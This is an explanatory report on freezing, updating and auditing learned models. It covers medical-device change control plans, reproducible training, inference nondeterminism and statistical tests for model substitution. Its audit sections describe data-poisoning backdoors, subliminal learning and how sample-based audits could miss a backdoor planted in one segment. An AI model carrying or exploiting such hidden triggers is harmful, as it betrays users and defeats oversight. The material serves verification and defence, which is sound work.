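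EASA's rules are still proposals. In November 2025 the agency published NPA 2025-07, a general set of specifications for trustworthy AI that would apply the EU's AI Act to aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would fit these specifications into the rules for each area of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was still moving towards such requirements in September 2026. In the meantime, EASA (2026) consulted until August on new guidance for systems that learn by trial and reward and for operations with no human present.

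The joint standard has also taken a long time. The committee started work in 2019, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. That month, SAE and EUROCAE (2025) told an FAA meeting that they aimed to publish in June 2026. EASA's September 2026 overview of its AI work doesn't mention a published version. EUROCAE has scheduled a supporting report and another on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

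There seems to be no public record of either regulator certifying a learned component for a safety-critical job on an airliner. EASA's September paper describes the industry as still exploring AI assistance for pilots.

### How the FDA began approving changes in advance

Medical regulators have much more experience with learned models. By June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most are used in radiology, cardiology or neurology, and none appeared to use generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Most makers obtained clearance by showing that their device was "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale.

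For years the FDA cleared only locked models, whose weights do not change in use (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019, *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*). A company that wanted to retrain its model generally had to apply again. This suited scanners and pumps, which are hard to alter after sale. A software company might have a better model within months, but patients couldn't benefit from it until the FDA had reviewed it.

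In 2019 the FDA proposed approving some changes in advance, and Congress gave this a legal basis in 2022. The agency issued final guidance in December 2024 and replaced it the following August with the current version of *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The company lists the changes it expects to make.
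- **Modification protocol.** It explains how it will develop, test and release each change, and what results the new version must achieve.
- **Impact assessment.** It sets out the benefits and risks of each change and how it will control the risks.

In practice, a company working under a plan trains a new version, tests it as agreed, and replaces one locked model with another. The plan does not let a device retrain itself in the hospital. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that a plan also doesn't cover new medical uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

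### One plan in use

Fibresolve, made by the California company Imvaria, analyses lung CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease, before they resort to a biopsy. The FDA first authorised it in 2024 and cleared a change control plan for it on 7 November 2025. The plan allows Imvaria to alter the model's architecture, train it on new data, or add inputs such as the patient's age, sex and breathing tests, provided that the model still uses the CT scan (FDA, 2025).

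The protocol is similar for all three. Imvaria must compare each new version with the previous one and apply the same statistical standards as in the original clearance. The impact assessment lists worse performance, overall or on patients from elsewhere, as the main risk. To control it, the company must evaluate the model on a test dataset and check the software itself. A significant change outside the plan needs a new application, and skipping this step breaks the law.

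Imvaria has since used the plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version of the software that combines the original model with a new one. The new model also uses age, sex and how much air the patient can breathe out. If any of this information is missing, the software uses the original model alone. The researchers, who include Imvaria's chief executive, say the plan was part of the original authorisation, but the FDA's summary shows that Imvaria added it later.

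They ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it detected | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients without the disease whom it correctly cleared | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The versions disagreed on ten patients, and version 2 was right about eight of them. Ten coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 11% of the time, so the improvement may be luck.

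Under the protocol, version 2 passed if the data could rule out a loss of 10 percentage points or more on either measure, so it didn't have to be an improvement. For the share of sick patients detected, the plausible range ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so it passed easily. A version with a plausible range from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 1 would also have passed, although it would probably have been worse than the version it replaced. The new version also had to meet the original device's minimum standards of detecting 30% of sick patients and correctly clearing 80% of the others.

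Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, but the patients' records date from 2005 to 2018. The test therefore can't show how well either version handles patients and scanners in 2026, and handling current patients and scanners well is one of the main reasons to update a medical model.

### Few plans and little retraining

Plans like Imvaria's are rare. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had such a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The public documents listed the planned changes for 90% of the plans, but described an impact assessment for only 72%. Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers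 to adoption have not been identified.

Radiology accounts for most of the plans. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, which covers the period up to April 2026, identified 34 radiology devices with plans, 22 of which the FDA cleared in 2025. The public summaries scored an average of 5 out of 8 for completeness, and none described continuous monitoring or a drop in performance that would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain these details, but hospitals can't see the plans. The FDA's database and its summaries didn't match for nine of the 34 devices, which makes it difficult even to count the plans.

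Companies rarely retrained their models before these plans existed. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) traced 416 AI devices through FDA documents up to July 2023. Manufacturers had updated 101 of them, but only six reported retraining on new data. Adding a task was far more common. For example, one company extended its software for finding wrist fractures to ankles and elbows. More models may have been retrained, because 22 devices had unexplained changes to the model. Wu and colleagues think companies have a stronger financial reason to advertise new features than to improve old ones. If so, easier approval alone won't lead to much more retraining.

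Developers also have to decide how thoroughly to retest an update. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, researchers fully retested software for reading breast X-rays when the developer changed the model's architecture, but considered this unnecessary after corrections to the code. Skipping the full retest saves work, but Knight Capital's losses began with a small code change that nobody had retested.

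### Accuracy under changed conditions

The main objection to locking a model is that hospitals buy new scanners, treat different patients and change how they practise, while the model still reflects its training data. Wu and colleagues measured a version of this problem with models that detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. They trained models at three American hospitals and tested each one at the other two.

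They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen X-ray showing the condition above one that doesn't. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The most extreme result came from a model trained at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and then used at Beth Israel in Boston:

| Model | AUC on NIH X-rays | AUC on Beth Israel X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at NIH | 0.835 | 0.645 |
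| Retrained on 5,000 Beth Israel X-rays | 0.691 | 0.883 |

The locked model performed much worse in Boston. Retraining more than made up for the loss, but it made the model worse at the original hospital. Across all six pairs of hospitals, retraining raised the AUC by an average of 0.075 at the new hospital and lowered it by 0.176 at the original one. If the company had sent the update to every customer, it would have harmed some of the patients it already served. Training on X-rays from both hospitals might have avoided much of this decline, but the study didn't test that.

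A company could instead give each hospital its own retrained model. Each model would probably suit that hospital's patients better, but a thousand hospitals would have a thousand models to test and track. Local retraining would also bring back the variation that a freeze is supposed to remove.

The experiment compared places, not years, and used research models instead of commercial products. It therefore provides good evidence that accuracy depends on local conditions, but doesn't show how quickly a locked model loses accuracy. This is hard to measure for models already in use. *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for monitoring medical AI, points out that companies don't have to report a gradual decline to the FDA. If a model goes from missing one case in ten to missing two, each missed case still looks like an ordinary mistake. A hospital therefore needs to keep checking the accuracy of a locked model.

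### How approved changes add up

Frequent updates create the opposite risk. A series of small changes, each acceptable on its own, can turn a good device into a poor one. Feng and colleagues call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, where a new drug may only have to be nearly as good as the last one.

Suppose a device detects 90% of cases. The rules allow an update if it lowers detection by at most 2 percentage points from the current version and raises fewer false alarms. If five updates in a row each lowered detection by 2 points and slightly reduced false alarms, all five would pass, but the device would then detect only 80% of cases. Comparing each update with the original device instead would keep detection at or above 88%, but a device that had improved to 95% could still fall to 88%.

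Bad updates can also pass their tests by chance. If each one has a 5% probability of passing and a company submits 20, the probability that at least one gets through is about 64%.

In Feng and colleagues' simulations, the simple approval rules often let performance decline in this way. The researchers also designed stricter rules that account for how many updates a company has already tested and use newly collected patient data each time. These rules controlled the decline without blocking many useful updates. But the simulations assumed that the patient population and the source of data never changed, so they left out the conditions in which hospitals need updates most.

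Fibresolve's plan gives some protection, because each version must meet the original standards as well as pass the comparison with its predecessor. The FDA's ordinary route has a similar weakness from one product to the next. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* warns that when a company shows its device is equivalent to an earlier one that was itself cleared this way, gaps in the evidence can pass down the chain.

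### Foreseen changes in the EU and China

The EU's AI Act requires a formal assessment before a company sells a high-risk AI system, and another if it substantially modifies the system. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that changes the company defined and documented at the first assessment are exempt. The exemption closely resembles the FDA's plan, but the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of a change must be, so a company can't tell whether "retraining on new scans" is enough or whether it has to specify the hospitals, the number of scans and the required results.

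The timetable has also slipped. The requirements for AI in medical devices and other regulated products were due to apply from 2 August 2027, according to *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 August 2028 at the latest. The EU Council gave final approval to the revised rules in June 2026, as reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

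A proposed reform would add change control plans to European medical device law too. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost and paperwork of a new assessment now often lead manufacturers to sell models that never change. It also cautions that plans help only with changes a company can predict when it applies, and that such predictions are hard for the most innovative devices. The same limit applies to products built on another company's chat model, because their makers may not know how or when the model will change.

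China also requires locked models, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. Its regulator normally reviews every change of algorithm. If a company only adds training data, the change counts as major when it makes a statistically significant difference to performance, and the company can handle minor changes itself. A company that tests on fewer patients is therefore less likely to need the regulator's approval. For example, if retraining reduces the share of cases detected from 90% to 85%, the difference will usually not be significant when the company tests each version on 100 separate patients with the disease, but it almost always will be with 1,000 patients per version.

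## Retraining a model to verify its origin

Medical regulators largely rely on a company's own account of how it trained a model. Debian's rebuilders can instead check a package's origin by recompiling its source and comparing hashes. An auditor could try the same with a model by retraining it and comparing the hash of the new weights with that of the released weights. Hatta argues in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) that advanced AI should meet this standard.

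To get the same file, the auditor would have to repeat all of these:

- The training data, in the same order. Training adjusts the weights after each batch of examples, so the same documents in a different order produce different weights.
- The random choices, such as the starting weights. A program generates these from a number called a seed, but the same seed can give different results on different makes of chip.
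- The training code and its settings, including how far to move the weights after each batch.
- The numerical libraries, compilers and drivers.
- The type of chip.
- The way the work is split among chips.

A Debian .buildinfo file records the code and tools used to build a package, and two different PCs can usually compile that code into identical packages. Training is much more sensitive to the hardware. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to training on the company's chips, tells engineers to keep the number of chips and the way work is divided among them constant. They also have to switch off automatic tuning, which picks the fastest version of a calculation and may pick a different one on the next run.

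Controlling the arithmetic is harder than keeping the data in order, which is becoming easier. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes software that delivers identical batches even if the number of chips changes.

### How rounding changes the weights

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest. A standard 64-bit number holds about 16 digits, so adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ just gives 10²⁰ again. The order of a sum can therefore change its result:

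(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

Training rarely combines numbers that far apart, but it often uses formats with only two or three digits. With three digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds back to 1.00, so adding 0.004 twice changes nothing. Adding the two small numbers together first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. Developers split long sums among many chips. Using four chips instead of two groups the numbers differently, which changes the last digit of some weights.

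These tiny changes can grow, because each batch starts from the weights that the previous one left. *MoE Pretraining* (Xin, 2026) measured this in small mixture-of-experts language models, in which a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. Xin trained the same model repeatedly, changing only how the work was divided. After eight batches, the predictions had changed about one 25-millionth as much as they would with a new random seed. By the end of training, they had changed about 80% as much as with a new seed.

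Changing a single weight by the smallest possible amount had the same effect. When two experts had almost equal scores, a rounding difference could change which one the router chose. The experts then learned from different examples, and the two runs diverged. Models without a router were more stable. They ended up 12% as different as a new seed would have made them in 32-bit arithmetic, and 58% as different in 16-bit arithmetic.

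The altered models were as accurate as the original, but their most likely next token differed from the original's about 31% of the time. Xin trained these models only briefly, so the figure may not apply to large models. Still, an auditor who follows the recipe on a different number of chips could easily get different weights and noticeably different outputs.

### Making training repeatable

One remedy is to do every sum in a fixed order, however many chips share the work. Microsoft's RepDL, a 2025 software library, does this and standardises rounding. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists it as a tool for making AI calculations reproducible in both training and use. *Verde* (2025) describes RepOps, a similar library from the company Gensyn. At the time, RepOps could reproduce results on different machines only if each used a single chip, and on some machines it added 300% to the training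 time of a small language model.

Making one type of machine repeat its own results is easier. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes software that does this with "minimal performance overhead". Parts of a chip often add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish. In DeepSeek's version, each part keeps its own subtotal, and the chip then adds the subtotals in a fixed order. Building such software takes expertise. AMD got a cut-down version of DeepSeek's model to repeat its results exactly on AMD chips, but the tested configuration can handle only short texts because so many optimisations were turned off.

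Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model produces its own training data. The model attempts a task, software scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, by Hu, Huang and colleagues, describes a setting in verl, an open-source training program, that makes two runs match bit for bit. The setting typically slows training by 10 to 30%. The slowdown can be much worse if a second model does the scoring, because that model has to handle one request at a time. Hu and colleagues' example test uses a model with 0.5 billion weights, as does a similar guide, vLLM's *Reproducibility*.

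The verl setting doesn't work if the model uses outside tools over several turns. A web search might take one second today and three tomorrow, so the model's requests arrive in a different order. Hu and colleagues consider this variation inherent to such training. The gap is serious because developers increasingly want models that can use tools. Developers could record every tool's replies and timing for an auditor to replay, but the auditor would then have to trust the recording.

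### Finding faults at ByteDance

Most engineers want repeatable training for debugging. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, uses for this. Engineers run a suspect job and a reference job from the same starting point, with the same data and seeds. The tool fingerprints the numbers entering and leaving each main part of the model, then reports the first place where the two jobs differ.

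In one run on about a thousand chips, a fault corrupted a few numbers on a single chip. Engineers failed to find the cause in five days of searching, but OpGuard found it in about 15 minutes. ByteDance has used the tool to diagnose 20 faults, on jobs of up to 512 chips. It usually slows training by 25 to 45%, and its most thorough setting almost doubles the running time.

A lighter version of OpGuard also found 21 machines that made silent calculation errors despite passing the manufacturers' health checks. Machines like these could make an honest developer fail an audit, because if one corrupted a number in the original run, a repeat on healthy machines would give different weights. In one case at ByteDance, an error appeared in a run on 1,024 machines but not in a repeat on 512, because the repeat had left out the faulty machine. A mismatch is therefore a good reason to investigate, but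 weak evidence of cheating on its own.

### The largest models so far

Nobody seems to have published a complete second training run that reproduced a large language model bit for bit. Google came close with PaLM, which had up to 540 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues note that its engineers could restart training from any saved point and get identical results. But they did this on Google's own carefully controlled system, so it was far from an independent rebuild.

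Gensyn's Open-1B is much smaller, but outsiders can check it. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026, *OPEN-1B*) trained the 1.61-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens, using 48 Nvidia H100 chips for 27.8 days. They released the data, the code and a hash for every training step. Anyone can repeat a step on one computer, even with a different make of chip, and compare its hash with the released one. This required a newer version of RepOps that also controls how chips round products, treat numbers very close to zero and generate random numbers.

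The researchers put the slowdown at about five times compared with standard software, excluding the time spent computing hashes. Their measurements imply a slowdown of about 6.7 times with hashing switched on, as it was in the real run. Partly because training was so slow, they used a tenth of the data used to train OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. Open-1B averaged 50.1 on ten standard tests, against 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B.

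Google has also repeated a larger training run without trying to match every bit. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) retrained an open model of 7 billion parameters on about 5.93 trillion tokens, using Google's chips and software instead of the original ones. The new model closely matched the old one in tests, even though they had simplified the schedule for adjusting the weights and used the publicly released version of the data mix. This helps anyone who wants to reuse a recipe, but it also means an auditor can't rely on similar test scores to rule out a small amount of undisclosed data, because scores can match even when the recipe has changed.

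### Checking part of a run

Repeating a whole training run is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to check parts of it. During training, developers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. An auditor can load one checkpoint, train on the data that came next, and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. Jia and colleagues proposed a scheme of this kind, called proof-of-learning, in 2021.

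Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud developed the idea further in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They use the fact that a model temporarily does unusually well on examples it was just trained on. If the developer says that certain documents were used just before a checkpoint, the model saved at that checkpoint should do better on them than on similar documents it wasn't trained on.

These methods allow for small differences between the original run and the repeat, because ordinary training isn't reproducible. Donaghy and colleagues object that the methods could miss a backdoor, since planting one takes only a few documents. Open-1B's hashes don't allow for any difference. A step in the main part of its training took 28 seconds on 48 chips, so a single H100 would need about 22 minutes to repeat it at the same speed per chip. Repeating all 80,957 steps would take that chip more than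 three and a half years, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to share the work.

Checking a random sample is likely to catch widespread cheating but not isolated cheating. Suppose an auditor divides the training run into 810 segments of about 100 steps and repeats 20 of them. If the developer cheated in 10% of the segments, the auditor has an 88% chance of catching at least one. If the developer cheated in only one segment, the chance is 2.5%, and the auditor would have to repeat 770 segments to raise it to 95%.

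A single segment might be enough to plant a backdoor. Each step in the main part of Open-1B's training used about 3,500 documents, so a few hundred harmful ones would fit into one step. However, the backdoor might not survive the rest of training. Spreading the documents over the whole run could make it last, but would also affect many more segments and make the cheating easy to catch.

Partial checking depends on other conditions too:

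- The developer has to publish hashes of the checkpoints and data before learning which segments the auditor will choose. Otherwise it could prepare honest versions of only those segments.
- The starting weights have to come from an agreed seed, or the developer could start with a model it had already trained in secret.
- The auditor needs the training data, which may be private or copyrighted. Hatta reports that some Debian developers would reject most supposedly open models because nobody can redistribute their data.
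- The audit has to cover all later training, up to the file that people use. A perfect audit of the first stage would reveal nothing about a behaviour that the developer added afterwards.

A developer could also complete many honest training runs with different seeds and release the model whose behaviour it liked best. An audit of that model's run would find nothing wrong. Choi and colleagues limit this by having the developer commit to a seed in advance.

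### The cost of a full rerun

The Nix researchers' rebuilds took an average of a little over a minute of computing per package. Training Open-1B, a single small model, took about 32,000 chip-hours, more than twice as many hours as all of their rebuilds together, and on much more expensive hardware.

Developers rarely publish the cost of training a frontier model, but suppose one run uses $300 million of computing. At $1 per computer-hour, rebuilding an average Nix package costs about two cents, so the same money would pay for 15 billion package rebuilds. Few organisations could repeat a frontier run even once, whereas Debian can ask several independent groups to rebuild everything it ships.

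If the run used Gensyn's method and had the same fivefold slowdown, the cost would rise to $1.5 billion. The developer would also have to pay this much for the original run, because an auditor can reproduce the sums only if the original chips did them in the agreed order.

Auditors could avoid most of this extra cost by using the same type of chip and dividing the work the same way. Xin notes that Nvidia's training software guarantees identical results only under these conditions. A regulator with its own cluster could then repeat 20 of the 810 segments for about $7 million. That seems much more realistic than a full rerun, but ordinary users would have to trust the regulator. With Open-1B, anyone with a suitable computer can check a step themselves.

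### Why reading the data isn't enough

If a regulator pays for a full training rerun and the weights match, reviewers will have the model's training data, but the data doesn't show what the model learned from it. When an ordinary program's build is reproduced, reviewers can read the source and work out what each part does, though they sometimes miss a well-hidden flaw.

The amount of data is one obstacle. Open-1B's collection contains about 332 million documents, and spending one minute on each would take about 630 years without a break.

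A tiny share of those documents can change how a model behaves. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and added documents meant to make them produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. In Open-1B's collection, 250 documents would be fewer than one in a million. The planted behaviour was simple and harmless, though, and the result may not hold for much larger models or more complicated behaviour.

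Reviewers might recognise such documents if they found them, but *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud, Le and colleagues, describes data with nothing suspicious in it. The researchers set up a model to name owls as its favourite animal and had it generate lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number, then trained a second copy of the original model on the lists. After this training, the second copy named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before. The same method also passed on harmful tendencies, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with obvious negative associations.

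The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different original models. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Schrodi and colleagues reproduced it but found it fragile, since paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress it. Still, the dependence on the original model makes the data even harder to review. The same list of numbers can change one model's preferences but not another's, so reviewers can't judge the list without considering the model that will learn from it.

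An exact rerun would not expose either kind of data. An auditor who repeated the training on the owl-loving model's numbers would get a second owl-loving model with the same hash. Thompson hid his attack in a compiler, outside the source that programmers could read, whereas here everything is in the declared data and reviewers still can't see how it will affect the model.

Matching weights would establish that the declared data, code and starting weights produced the released file. This would rule out undisclosed training data and later edits to the weights. But people can know exactly which documents a model learned from without knowing what it learned, so Donaghy and colleagues go too far when they say that an audit lets people be "absolutely certain which biases may be present".

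The record would be more useful after someone had found a harmful behaviour. Investigators could remove the documents they suspected of causing it, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappeared. They would need several runs with and without those documents, since Xin's results suggest that even a trivial change can produce a noticeably different model. This is affordable for a small model, but each run for a frontier model would cost as much as the original training run.

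## Identical weights and identical behaviour

A matching hash can show which training run produced a model's weights. People who want to freeze a model usually care more about what it does, and the same weights file can give different answers from one hour to the next. Two different files can also produce identical behaviour.

### Two files, one function

For example, a tiny network might have one input, x, and two hidden units, which do the calculations between the input and the output. Each unit multiplies x by a weight and adds a constant. Unit 1 calculates 2x − 1, and unit 2 calculates −x + 3. Each unit then replaces a negative result with zero. The output is 4 times unit 1's result plus 5 times unit 2's result.

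If x is 2, the units give 3 and 1, so the output is 4 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 17. If the two units are swapped, along with all their connections, they give 1 and 3, and the output is 5 × 1 + 4 × 3 = 17. The two networks give the same output for every other value of x too. But the first file stores 2, −1, −1, 3, 4, 5 and the second stores −1, 3, 2, −1, 5, 4, so their hashes differ.

A layer of ten hidden units can be arranged in 3,628,800 mathematically equivalent orders, but a hash check would accept only one of them. In a large network, reordering the units can change the output slightly, because adding thousands of numbers in a different order can change the rounding. Rounding is also the main reason the same weights file can give different answers to the same question.

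### One prompt, 80 answers

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports an experiment in which researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open model with 235 billion parameters. They had turned randomness off, so the software always picked the most likely next token. The model still produced 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

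All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City".

A model with identical weights can give different outputs for the same request. Thinking Machines Lab found that the main cause was variation in the number of requests a server processes together in a batch, which depends on how busy the server is. Engineers often blame the many processors on a chip, which can finish their work in an unpredictable order, but the lab found that repeating the same multiplication on the same data gave the same bits every time.

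*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this changes the order of additions. A chip with two processors has to add four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request. If there is one request, the chip splits the sum so that neither processor is idle. One adds a and b, the other adds c and d, and the chip combines the results. If there are four requests, each processor takes whole requests and adds the numbers from left to right. As in training, the two groupings can round to different results.

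Batch-invariant routines fix this by calculating in the same order for every batch size. If a calculation covers 1,000 earlier tokens, ordinary software might split them into four pieces of 250 on a quiet server and fewer pieces on a busy one. A batch-invariant routine always splits them into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. When the researchers switched to such routines, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

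### How far the answers drift

Settings other than batch size also matter. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) turned randomness off and ran four open models in 12 settings, covering every combination of two types of Nvidia chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. One of the tests was AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard mathematics problems.

The score of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 settings, or nearly three problems. Its answers to the same problem also varied in length, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. These figures appear in the paper's summary as "up to" 9% and 9,000 tokens, which makes them sound like the largest differences, but the best and worst settings must have been more than 17 points apart to produce a standard deviation that high. Scores varied much less for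 two models that don't reason at length, with standard deviations below 2 points.

These small errors matter when two tokens are almost tied. In one of the paper's examples, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another run. Once the software picks a different word, the rest of the answer builds on it.

Even rare flips make long answers likely to diverge. If rounding flips one token in a thousand, the chance that a 1,000-token answer contains no flip is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so 63% of such answers diverge. If rounding flips only one token in 10,000, about 10% of 1,000-token answers diverge, but 95% of 30,000-token answers still do. Reasoning models can produce answers that long.

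*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used the same formula with flip rates estimated from real runs. In the median case, the formula predicted 1.5 times the observed divergence, which is close enough to suggest that near-ties are the main cause. The paper compared three types of Nvidia chip. Depending on the model and the test, between 31% and 100% of problems got a different answer on at least one type.

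More precise arithmetic greatly reduces divergence. For the small reasoning model, Yuan and colleagues found that over 90% of answers to another set of problems diverged with 16-bit numbers, which keep two or three digits, compared with 2.2% with 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven. Using 32-bit numbers roughly doubles the memory and time a model needs. Cooper and colleagues found that cutting the rounding error to a tenth also cuts the flips to about a tenth, so added precision never eliminates them.

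A changed prompt can look just like a hardware fault. One of the models in the chip comparison came with a template that inserts the current date into the prompt. When a series of tests ran past midnight, the new date alone changed up to 37.6% of the answers. Even if an operator froze the weights, the software and the chips, the model's answers would still change with the date.

### The price of repeatable answers

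Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 requests to a small model on one chip. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, took 26 seconds. The first version with repeatable output took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, which is the source of the often-quoted 61.5% slowdown.

The developers of SGLang, a rival program, soon achieved a smaller slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average of 34.35%, with individual tests ranging from 24% to 46%. SGLang can also repeat answers when sampling is random, because it generates the random numbers from a seed the user supplies with each request. LMSYS still recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging.

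Slowdowns measured in 2026 have often been larger than before, partly because researchers tested larger models and busier servers. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needs a repeatable answer can force the whole batch onto slower routines and cut the server's output by 56%. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% on much larger models, enough to make the same work take almost four times as long.

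Their remedy keeps the fast routines and fixes the batch size. The server reads prompts one at a time, then always generates tokens in batches of 256, filling any empty places with dummy entries. This produced between 15 and 324% more output than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It suits a busy server, since on a quiet one most of the computation goes into dummy entries. *LLM-42* instead has the server generate tokens quickly, check them with a fixed-order calculation and redo any that differ. Only the requests that need repeatable answers need this extra work.

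Batch-invariant routines don't help when an operator changes the number of chips that share each sum, because this also regroups the additions. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) solve this by arranging the additions in a fixed tree. To add eight numbers, their software always adds four neighbouring pairs, then adds those totals in twos, then adds the last two. The additions are the same whether one chip does the whole tree, two do half each, or four do one pair each.

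One experiment tested an 8-billion-parameter model with 12 combinations of chip count and batch size. Ordinary software gave 12 different answers to every AIME problem. Batch-invariant routines reduced this to about eight, and adding the tree reduced it to one. Together, the two measures increased running time by 22 to 63%.

Reproducing results on another type of chip is harder still, because different chips round some operations differently. Cooper and colleagues restricted the model's main calculations to operations that an international standard defines down to the last bit. Those calculations then matched exactly on all three types of chip. Across 12 combinations of model and test, the answers still differed on only one problem.

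Operators also need to check that a "deterministic" setting works for their own model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang by varying the batch, the way the software divided long prompts, and its reuse of earlier computation. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of four configurations matched in every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, all four failed in every category. Their own system, which comes with a computer-checked proof, matched in all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. They point out that determinism doesn't guarantee correct output, since a system that always returned zeros would also be deterministic.

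### What should count as the same

Many users don't need exact repetition. Someone who asks about Feynman probably doesn't mind whether they read that he was born in Queens or in New York City.

A looser standard is that each possible answer should be as likely from one system as from the other, even if two runs give different answers. This makes sense for chatbots, which usually run with some randomness.

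Developers more often compare test scores, which are much weaker evidence of identical behaviour. Two models that each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly may fail on completely different questions, so that on 40 of them one model is right and the other is wrong. Xin's retrained models were equally accurate but often preferred different tokens, which is good evidence that this happens. Scores can also make a single model look like two. A reader could easily have mistaken the best and worst AIME scores of Yuan and colleagues' small model for the scores of different models.

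Some evidence also comes from commercial services. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared several versions of Meta's Llama models on a programming test. Differences in score explained only about 39% of the variation in how much the versions' answers differed. In one pair with similar scores, one version wrote incorrect code and the other wrote gibberish. This evidence is thin, because in many such pairs both versions failed more than 90% of the problems.

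These comparisons are poor tests of conduct in rare situations, which matters most for safety. Suppose two models behave alike except that one deletes a customer's files in one conversation out of 10,000. An audit of 250 ordinary conversations has about a 2.5% chance of including a deletion. If the behaviour depends on a secret phrase, as with a backdoor, ordinary conversations will almost never trigger it.

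### Testing a service from outside

Customers who use a model over the internet can't hash its weights, and some providers save money by quietly running a cheaper model. Gao and colleagues designed a statistical test to detect this substitution. The auditor collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from the service, and the same number from the published weights. The test counts how many positions match in pairs of answers to the same prompt.

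Suppose two answers from the published weights match in 20 of 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service, but an answer from the weights and an answer from the service match in only 12. The distance between the two groups is 20 + 20 − 2 × 12 = 16. To see whether chance could explain this, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the groups many times and recalculate the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, the service is probably running something other than the published weights.

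In simulations, the test's median power, or probability of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% against compressed or watermarked versions of a model, but much lower against a version that differed only in using 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models failed the test. The outputs of some differed from those of Meta's weights as much as a completely different model's would have.

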